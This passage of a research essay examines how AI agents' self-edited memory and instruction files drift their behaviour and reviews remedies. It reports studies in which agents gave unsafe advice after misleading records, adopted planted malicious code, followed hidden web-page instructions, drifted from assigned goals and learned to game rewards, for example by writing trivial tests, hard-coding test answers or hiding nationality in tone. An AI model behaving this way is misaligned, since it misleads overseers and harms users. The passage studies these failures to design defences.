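*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) reports a memory test of a newer set of 11 models, each given 40 cases divided among sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case contained a record of past actions and the feedback they had received, followed by a new query. In customer service, ten of the models gave unsafe responses in at most 10% of cases without the record and in 90–100% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave none in any field, with or without the record, and GPT-5.2 gave none in finance.

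Because these records came with the test cases, the results show how agents respond to a misleading history, but not how often agents write one.

An example from Shao and colleagues' version of the test shows how much the response depends on which model reads the record. The record showed that sending users to hospital had led to low user satisfaction. When a user reported a gunshot wound, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing, while Claude Sonnet 4 told the user to call emergency services at once.

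Liu and colleagues' tool results are harder to interpret. In 25 pairs of tasks, an agent made a tool for the first task and could reuse it in a more sensitive second one. Unsafe reuse ranged from 24% for GPT-5.2 to 56% for Gemini 3 Pro. In another 371 cases, agents searching for code adopted repositories containing planted malicious code 82–95% of the time. Both rates were zero before the agents could extend their tools, but that baseline means little because an agent with no stored tools or outside code can't fail either test. The planted code is also an outside attack, whereas drift builds up from the agent's own writes.

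In one case from the same report, self-editing did no measurable harm. Agents spent 48 hours on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, and could rewrite the files containing their core instructions. Liu and colleagues took one agent's edited file, gave it to four models, and tested them against 30 web pages with hidden malicious instructions. The attacks succeeded less often against all four models. The success rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3% for Qwen3-32B, but for two of the models only one fewer attack succeeded.

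Liu and colleagues suggest that the agents learned caution from the forum, where 34 of the 100 most popular posts discussed safety. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) describes the opposite pattern in closed groups with no outside feedback, where agents that refused at first stopped refusing as their own conversation accumulated. The paper explains this by analogy with rising entropy, which is hard to test. A simpler explanation is that the agents were influenced by what they read, which could account for both results.

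### Restoring the instructions but keeping the memories

If a self-edit changes an agent's behaviour, a developer may try to undo the change by restoring the old file. Tallam, who ranks the layers of an agent by how hard they are to oversee, tested whether this works. The original self-description instructed the agent to be careful, thorough and open about uncertainty, while an edited version instructed it to be concise and decisive, with few caveats.

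GPT-4.1-mini answered five workplace questions, such as whether to roll out a security patch when the data was incomplete. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 1 to 7 on how strongly they showed the edited style and how well they matched the self-description in use at the time.

| Condition | Self-description | Memories | Edited style | Fit with self-description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Original | None | 2.0 | 7.0 |
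| Edit only | Edited | None | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit with memory | Edited | Formed under the edit | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Restored | Original | Formed under the edit | 5.4 | 3.6 |

Tallam measures the residue as the share of the original change that remained:

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

Tallam calls the experiment preliminary, and it is so small that changing the judge's score for one of the five answers by one point would have moved the average by 0.2 and the residue by 0.04. The edited style also reached the maximum score before the agent had any memories, so the third condition can't show whether memory strengthened the style.

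A more basic problem is that the memories contained users' requests for quick, decisive advice. Users made these requests repeatedly while the edited description was in force, and one asked the agent to remember that for this team "speed and momentum matter more than completeness". An agent that still gave brisk answers after its original self-description was restored may simply have been doing what its users wanted.

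An experimenter could separate the effects of the requests and the edit by adding a condition in which the agent receives the same requests under the *original* self-description. If that agent also scored 5.4, the edit would have contributed nothing to the residue. If it scored 3.0, the requests would account for 1.0 of the 3.4 points, and the edit would account for the other 2.4 through its effect on what the agent stored.

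Some of the responsiveness may still be harmful. One test question involved a suspicious payment, and a team that likes short answers has not agreed to skip the checks on it. *The Memory Trap* found the same kind of overgeneralisation in agents that stopped asking for confirmation. But nothing in Tallam's experiment rewarded the agent for preserving the edited style, so the residue is not evidence that the agent was protecting that style.

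### Losing the assigned goal over a long run

Other experiments follow an agent through a long task and measure how far it departs from its assigned goal. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, had agents manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told them to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders pressed them to reduce emissions instead. The measure of drift was

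0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned investment − misaligned investment) / total budget,

so an agent with 80% of its budget in the right shares and 20% in the wrong ones scores 0.2.

GPT-4o-mini drifted from its assigned goal, but the seven newer models and variants showed essentially no drift over 30 steps. Menon and colleagues also gave the newer models the history of a drifting GPT-4o-mini run and let them continue it for ten steps. Several carried on in the same direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the assigned goal.

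Not all of this reflects a changed goal. In a harder version whose system prompt told the agent to switch goals partway through, several models put new money into the right shares but didn't sell the old ones. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt required the agent to use its whole budget. Unclear instructions also contributed, since GPT-5-mini did poorly under a vaguer prompt but recovered fully once the prompt explicitly included existing holdings in the budget.

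An agent can also stick to a goal for too long. In another test, the experimenters changed the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps, leaving the model with a history of work towards the old goal. Qwen3-235B and the non-thinking version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, profit. Measuring only departures from the original goal would have counted this failure as stability.

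Inherited histories had much less effect in a second environment, where agents decided the order of patients in an emergency room queue. All the tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and 30 steps is short for a current agent. The experiments also passed on full transcripts, whereas a notes file usually contains only selected parts of the history. The experiments are still good evidence that a model that resists direct pressure may follow a bad example in its context.

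*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two ways an agent can lose its goal. In commitment drift, the goal is missing from later contexts, so a causal diagram would have no information link from the goal to a later decision. In binding drift, the link is intact because the goal is still in the context, but the model no longer connects the goal with the object it concerns. Reloading the goal before each session would address commitment drift but might do nothing for binding drift. Menon and colleagues' models don't fit either description neatly, because many identified the right goal and then failed to act on it.

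### Telling a side effect from an incentive

A change can be hard to classify, as one of Shao and colleagues' longer runs shows. A customer-service agent based on Qwen2.5-72B handled 100 rounds of simulated conversations and stored its experiences. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as a way to earn ratings.

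This change followed a reward, which may have caused it in one of two ways. The later sessions may have copied whatever the record showed as successful, or the earlier session may have written the record to bring about more refunds. Only the second involves an incentive to shape later behaviour. An experimenter could distinguish both explanations from a pure side effect by changing who gains and what the users reward.

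| Explanation | If the writer gains nothing from later ratings | If users start to penalise refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Side effect of notes about getting tasks done | The change persists | The change persists |
| Later sessions copy what earned high ratings | The change persists | The change reverses once memory contains enough new ratings |
| The writer aims at later ratings | The writer stops promoting refunds | The writer starts advising against refunds |

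The writer must know about the change before it writes, as in the test with unread notes. A habit learned from an earlier reward could still persist, so the experimenter would also need to train two copies of the writer and count later ratings towards the reward of only one.

Zhao and colleagues' experiments come closest to the first row. Their agents' lessons came from harmless tasks, no training took place, and the agents had nothing to gain from the harmful requests that followed. Menon and colleagues' results are less clear, because an agent that began to drift received messages praising its new direction. Rerunning the test without the praise would show how much of the drift depended on it.

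A 2026 survey, *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, puts more weight on reward. It argues that safety reduces performance, so any selection process that measures only performance will tend to remove it. Where that is true, caution affects the score, and losing it is more than a side effect. In the workflow search, refusing malicious requests could not have lowered the score, because the scored problems were ordinary programming tasks. A more general caution could have, if it also made the agent worse at those tasks. An experimenter could test this by running the search on two sets of harmless tasks, one where caution lowers the score and one where it doesn't. If refusals of malicious requests fell equally after both searches, caution's effect on the score would not explain the decline.

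The survey also calculates that losing 1% of safety compliance per generation would remove about 40% after 50 generations, since 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605. This assumes every generation loses the same proportion. The refund agent changed abruptly after a single event, and the agents on Moltbook became slightly safer, so a steady rate of loss is a poor default for predicting the effects of an agent's notes.

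## Design changes and the incentives they remove

Zhao and colleagues' agents became more willing to carry out harmful requests even though nothing rewarded them for it, so removing an incentive would not have prevented this. But when an agent does gain by shaping its later contexts, a developer can delete or weaken an arrow on the path from what the agent writes to the reward. Each design change in the table leaves some other influence in place.

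| Design change | Arrow it removes or weakens | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Score the work, not the agent's files | From the file to the evaluator | Anything in the work that the evaluator misjudges |
| Let a separate process write memory | From the agent's choice to memory | What the agent says, which the process summarises |
| Keep append-only records | From a later choice to an earlier entry | New entries, and false old ones |
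| Require human approval of edits | From a proposed edit to the file | Edits worded to win approval |
| Let the agent write only facts | From the agent's choice to its instructions | Facts that affect behaviour as an instruction would |
| Restore an earlier state | From old memory to later sessions | Changes outside the restored files |
| Limit training credit to one session | From the write to any reward that training counts | Rewards and approval within the session |
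| Plan by the present objective | From a changed objective to later actions, in the agent's plan | Accidental changes to the objective |

### Scoring the work instead of the report

In the audit example, a false "done" raises the agent's score because the evaluator relies on the agent's own entry. If the evaluator runs the tests instead, there is no arrow from the entry to the score, and a false entry no longer helps the agent. An honest progress note can still raise the score, because the next session may use it to do better work. Hiding reasoning text from graders likewise removes the arrow from the scratchpad to the score.

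The agent can still influence whatever the evaluator measures. If the agent wrote the tests, for example, running them gives no independent check. Everitt and colleagues also doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process will keep working as agents improve, because a capable enough agent may find a way around most defences. The main drawback is that checking takes effort, little for a bug fix with a good test suite but much more for a research plan.

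### Letting another process write the memory

A developer can take the choice of what to store away from the agent. In Waites's compaction program, a second model summarises the context. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a separate memory pipeline that runs in the background when a session starts, according to Vaughan (2026), in *Codex Built-In Memory Deep Dive*. The direct arrow D1 → M then becomes a longer path:

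D1 → what the agent says → summariser → M.

Suppose that in the repair example the summariser has a 0.6 probability of keeping a fault that the agent mentions once. Expected utility is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If the agent mentions the fault twice, and each mention independently has a 0.6 probability of being kept, the probability that at least one is kept rises to 0.84 and expected utility to 0.92. The agent therefore gains by repeating itself, so its incentive to influence what is remembered now applies to what it says in the conversation instead of what it writes in the file.

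In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted one false statement in an assistant's reply, which a memory updater then processed. The error reached memory in at least 125 of 144 conversations with one 7-billion-parameter model and at least 120 with another. Because the researchers planted the errors, the experiment shows that false statements in replies can easily reach memory, but not that agents exploit this.

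Summaries also lose information. Waites imagines a user who mentions a gambling problem and then talks about sports for four hours. If the summaries keep only the sports, the agent may later offer betting tips. Pinning the first message would prevent this, but letting the agent pin text restores a direct arrow from its actions to its later context.

### Append-only records and approval

In an append-only record, a later session can add entries but can't alter old ones. This protects evidence from revision, but it also preserves mistakes. Xiao and colleagues compared a memory the system kept rewriting with one that stored each exchange as a separate entry. Over 12 turns, a planted error became steadily less common in the rewritten memory but remained in the other. The comparison measured what stayed in memory, but an entry the agent never retrieves may do no harm.

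Keeping old versions partly avoids this drawback. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, every change to a memory in the company's service for running agents creates a version that nobody can alter. The agent can correct the current text, and developers can still inspect or recover the earlier text.

Human approval puts a reviewer between the proposed edit and the file:

D1 → proposed edit → reviewer → M → D2 → U.

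When a person must approve an edit, an agent that would gain from the edit also gains from getting it approved, so it may have a reason to describe the edit persuasively. Approval also takes the person's time, and later sessions use the old text until then.

Review works best when the reviewer can predict how the text will affect the agent, which is harder for memories than for a self-description. Tallam argues that reviews should keep pace with the deepest layer that is changing, not the most readable one. By that standard, approving every edit to CLAUDE.md is not enough if the team never looks at auto memory, which is harder to review.

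### Separate stores for facts and instructions

Another option is to let the agent record what it learns but not change its instructions. This deletes the arrow from its choices to its instructions. It also helps with a problem in TI-ignoring planning. When facts and objectives share a file, an agent that is indifferent to the objectives is also indifferent to the facts. If they are stored separately, a developer can make the agent indifferent to the objectives but not to the facts.

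Coding products have moved some way towards this. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Manage Claude's memory* used the word "memory" for project and user instruction files, which Claude Code loaded at launch. Anthropic's 2026 *How Claude remembers your project* separates CLAUDE.md files, which the user writes, from auto memory, which Claude writes. The division is partly a convention, since Claude can edit CLAUDE.md when a user asks. In OpenAI's Codex, memories are off by default. OpenAI's *Memories* advises teams to keep rules that must always apply in AGENTS.md or checked-in documents, and not to rely on memories alone for them.

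Other rules are enforced by software. In Anthropic's agent service, a developer can make a memory store read-only, and the file system then rejects any write to it. Each write to a writable store creates a new version labelled with the session that made it. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* gives the example of a read-only store for the whole organisation and writable stores for individual users.

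OpenAI restricts what Codex can change about its own set-up. In the default mode for editing a workspace, certain folders, including .git and .agents, are read-only. Codex asks for approval before editing files outside the workspace, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Codex loads a project's own settings, hooks and rules only if the project is trusted, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*. Even then, the project's settings can't change which provider supplies the model. That rule closes one route to replacing π_θ, but it does not by itself fix which of the provider's models the program calls.

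OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a policy in which higher-risk actions stop for review and the company keeps logs for audit. OpenAI also offers automatic approval review, in which a model rather than a person assesses eligible requests. This model may respond to small changes in wording, as the models in Nakayashiki's tests did, so a developer would need to measure its responses too.

Documentation shows what a product permits, not how well the rules prevent drift. A stored fact can also affect behavior as an instruction would. For example, a later session that reads "the last two users complained when asked for confirmation" may stop asking, even though the entry doesn't tell it to. Anthropic says that Claude treats both CLAUDE.md and auto memory as context, so separating them controls who writes the text, not how strongly the model responds to it. Many of the lessons in Zhao and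 colleagues' experiments described how to get things done, and could have entered a store for facts without breaking any rule.

The agent also loses the ability to correct its instructions. If it discovers that the test command has been renamed, it can record the new name, but in later sessions it will read that record alongside an instruction to use the old one.

### Restoring an earlier state

A reset cuts the arrow from old memory to later sessions. If it deletes everything, it deletes useful notes as well. Suppose a note costs the repair agent 0.1 to write, and a reset removes it before session 2 with probability ρ. Writing is then worth

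0.5 × (1 − ρ) − 0.1,

which is positive when ρ is below 0.8. Occasional resets therefore weaken the incentive to write without removing it, and they weaken it for helpful and harmful notes alike.

Restoring only part of an agent's state can let an earlier change keep affecting its behaviour through other routes. In Xiao and colleagues' causal graph, a false reply can lead to a later one through memory or through the user's next question, which may be based on the error. They planted an error and repaired the system shortly afterwards. On fixed test questions, restoring the dialogue alone reduced the remaining error by 27.5%, restoring memory alone by 70.2%, and restoring both by 98.3%. Much of the changed behaviour also remained in Tallam's revert experiment, which restored the self-description but kept the memories.

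The near-complete repair depended on a copy of the conversation that had never contained the error. A developer usually has only saved versions and must work out which came before the error. Restoring one also discards any useful entries made since.

### Limiting credit to one session

Training on one session at a time removes the reward for a note's later effects, but the agent may then stop writing notes that help. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to keep some of the benefit. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, training maximises

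r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a),

where r^I is the immediate reward for action a in state s, and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer may think far ahead, but must not base the estimate on what the action turned out to cause.

Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that, under MONA, an agent can have an incentive to control only the current state, its immediate reward and the overseer's approval. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it can also have an incentive to control all later states and rewards. Because a MONA agent can still have an incentive to control approval, it can gain by misleading the overseer.

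One experiment with MONA resembles an agent writing a file that will later decide its score. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote tests for a programming problem, and another model rated the tests for validity and correctness but not coverage. The first model then wrote code and was scored on whether it passed those tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests, which its code could pass without solving the problem. With MONA and the same rewards, it got lower measured scores but wrote better code according to separate, high-quality tests. The pattern held across ten training runs of each kind. The researchers had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer so that it would have room to improve, which makes the setting somewhat artificial.

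MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the same experiment, the model could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer.

The restriction on approval also matters. In another task, the model summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decided on the loan from the summary. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decision a fixed copy of a model made after reading the summary. The model being trained learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, and the decisions again depended on nationality. A developer who rewards a note according to how well a fixed reader performs with it would create the same kind of path.

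However, the agent won't learn a good strategy if the overseer fails to see its value. In a small grid world, the short-sighted agent couldn't do the task when approval was very inaccurate. It performed well again, without cheating, when rewards were counted over a few more steps. When they were counted over many steps, it learned to block a camera and collect a reward twice. A developer might similarly count rewards over the next two or three sessions, though the right number would depend on the task. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time and advised better monitoring first.

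### Present objectives and hidden ones

Everitt and colleagues find two general strategies behind nearly all their remedies for reward tampering. One evaluates the future with the current version of a sensitive variable, such as the present reward function. The other uses a latent variable, which the agent can't influence or directly observe. Both keep the sensitive variable off the path from the agent's actions to its reward.

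An agent that uses TI-ignoring planning follows the first strategy and also assumes that its later actions will follow its present objective. It therefore behaves inconsistently when the objective changes. In Everitt and colleagues' grid world, an agent might push rocks into the goal area for several steps, then push them out to make room for diamonds.

A language-model agent has no explicit reward function to hold fixed, so a developer would have to build a substitute. During training, the developer could save the instruction file before session 1 edits it, run session 2 with the saved copy, and have a fixed grader judge the result by the original instructions. Session 1 would then get no credit for any effect of its edit on session 2. Telling a deployed agent to plan this way would be much less reliable, because it may not follow the instruction.

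Everitt and colleagues describe two versions of the latent-variable strategy. In one, direct learning, the objective is whatever the user really wants, and the user's instructions are only evidence of it. This gives the agent a reason to make that evidence more informative, which is usually good but could include interrogating the user. For a language-model agent, CLAUDE.md would be evidence of the user's wishes, and a line the agent wrote should count for little. Labelling each write with its session would help identify such lines. Direct learning also requires a model of how people's instructions relate to what they want, which is harder to provide. The developer has to specify this relationship instead of learning it from data, because nobody observes the true objective.

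The counterfactual version uses the objective that would have resulted if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. A rough equivalent is a copy of the instruction file that only people can edit. But people edit in response to what the agent does, so the agent can still influence the copy indirectly. An agent that correctly worked out what would have happened could also ignore a real correction if people would not have made it under the safe policy.

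Both versions can take a lot of computation. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the strategies, so that the agent learns about a hidden objective but does not resist changes to the learning process. Users could then switch off the learning process if it caused trouble.

### Scoring only some effects of a write

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) give a more general method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call a part of the world, such as a user's political beliefs, delicate if it is hard to write a good reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A path-specific objective rewards an action only for effects that do not pass through the delicate part.

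To calculate it, the designer chooses a default action ā. If Z is the delicate variable and Z_ā is the value it would have had after the default, the score for action a is, apart from a constant,

U(a, Z_ā).

Z keeps the value it would have had anyway, while everything else responds to the agent's action. The diagram for this score has no path from the action to Z, so by the path rule the agent has no incentive to control Z.

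The designer can estimate Z_ā in three ways: by predicting what would happen under a trusted policy, by using a rule for how Z normally changes, or by keeping Z at its present value. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the third method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route earns 1 and a short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. If the agent is scored as though the person were still on the path, the short route looks worthless and the agent takes the long one. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent will use the short route.

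In the repair example, suppose a designer treats the whole note M as delicate because the agent could also use notes to manipulate later sessions. Writing a note carries a penalty of 0.1, and the default is a blank note.

| What session 1 does | Actual expected utility | Score with M held blank |
|---|---|---|
| Writes an accurate note | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Leaves the note blank | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The agent leaves the note blank, and actual utility is 0.5 when it could have been 0.9. A better default doesn't help. If the agent is scored as if a trusted writer had already left an accurate note, it gets 0.9 for writing and 1 for not writing, so it still leaves the note blank.

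The designer can exclude less from the score if facts and instructions are separate variables. The score can then use the facts as session 1 wrote them and the instructions as they stood before session 1 changed them. Session 1 gets full credit for naming the fault and none for changing session 2's instructions. This depends on how well the two are separated, because session 1 still gets credit for a fact that acts as an instruction.

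The score excludes only the channels the designer has identified. If it excludes M but not the project's code, the repair agent can still gain by recording the fault in a code comment. The comment may be harmless or even useful, but the designer has moved the incentive to the code instead of removing it.

Side effects remain even when the causal diagram is correct. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on simulated users who came to prefer whatever a recommendation system showed them. The method slowed the change in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations changed those preferences somewhat. Context swapping, the remedy from the 2020 work on learners that change their own inputs, slowed the change at first but led to more later.

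These scores can be difficult to estimate. Farquhar and colleagues show that, beyond a single time step, experiments can't identify the effects without further assumptions, although a simulation can. Estimation is easier for language-model agents in a sandbox, because a developer can save the state of the project, replace the note and run session 2 again, though each comparison requires an extra run.

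Ordinary logs are a poor substitute. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) points out that the retrieval process determines which effects of memory we can learn from the data. If the program never fetches a note, we can't tell from its logs what a session would have done after reading it.
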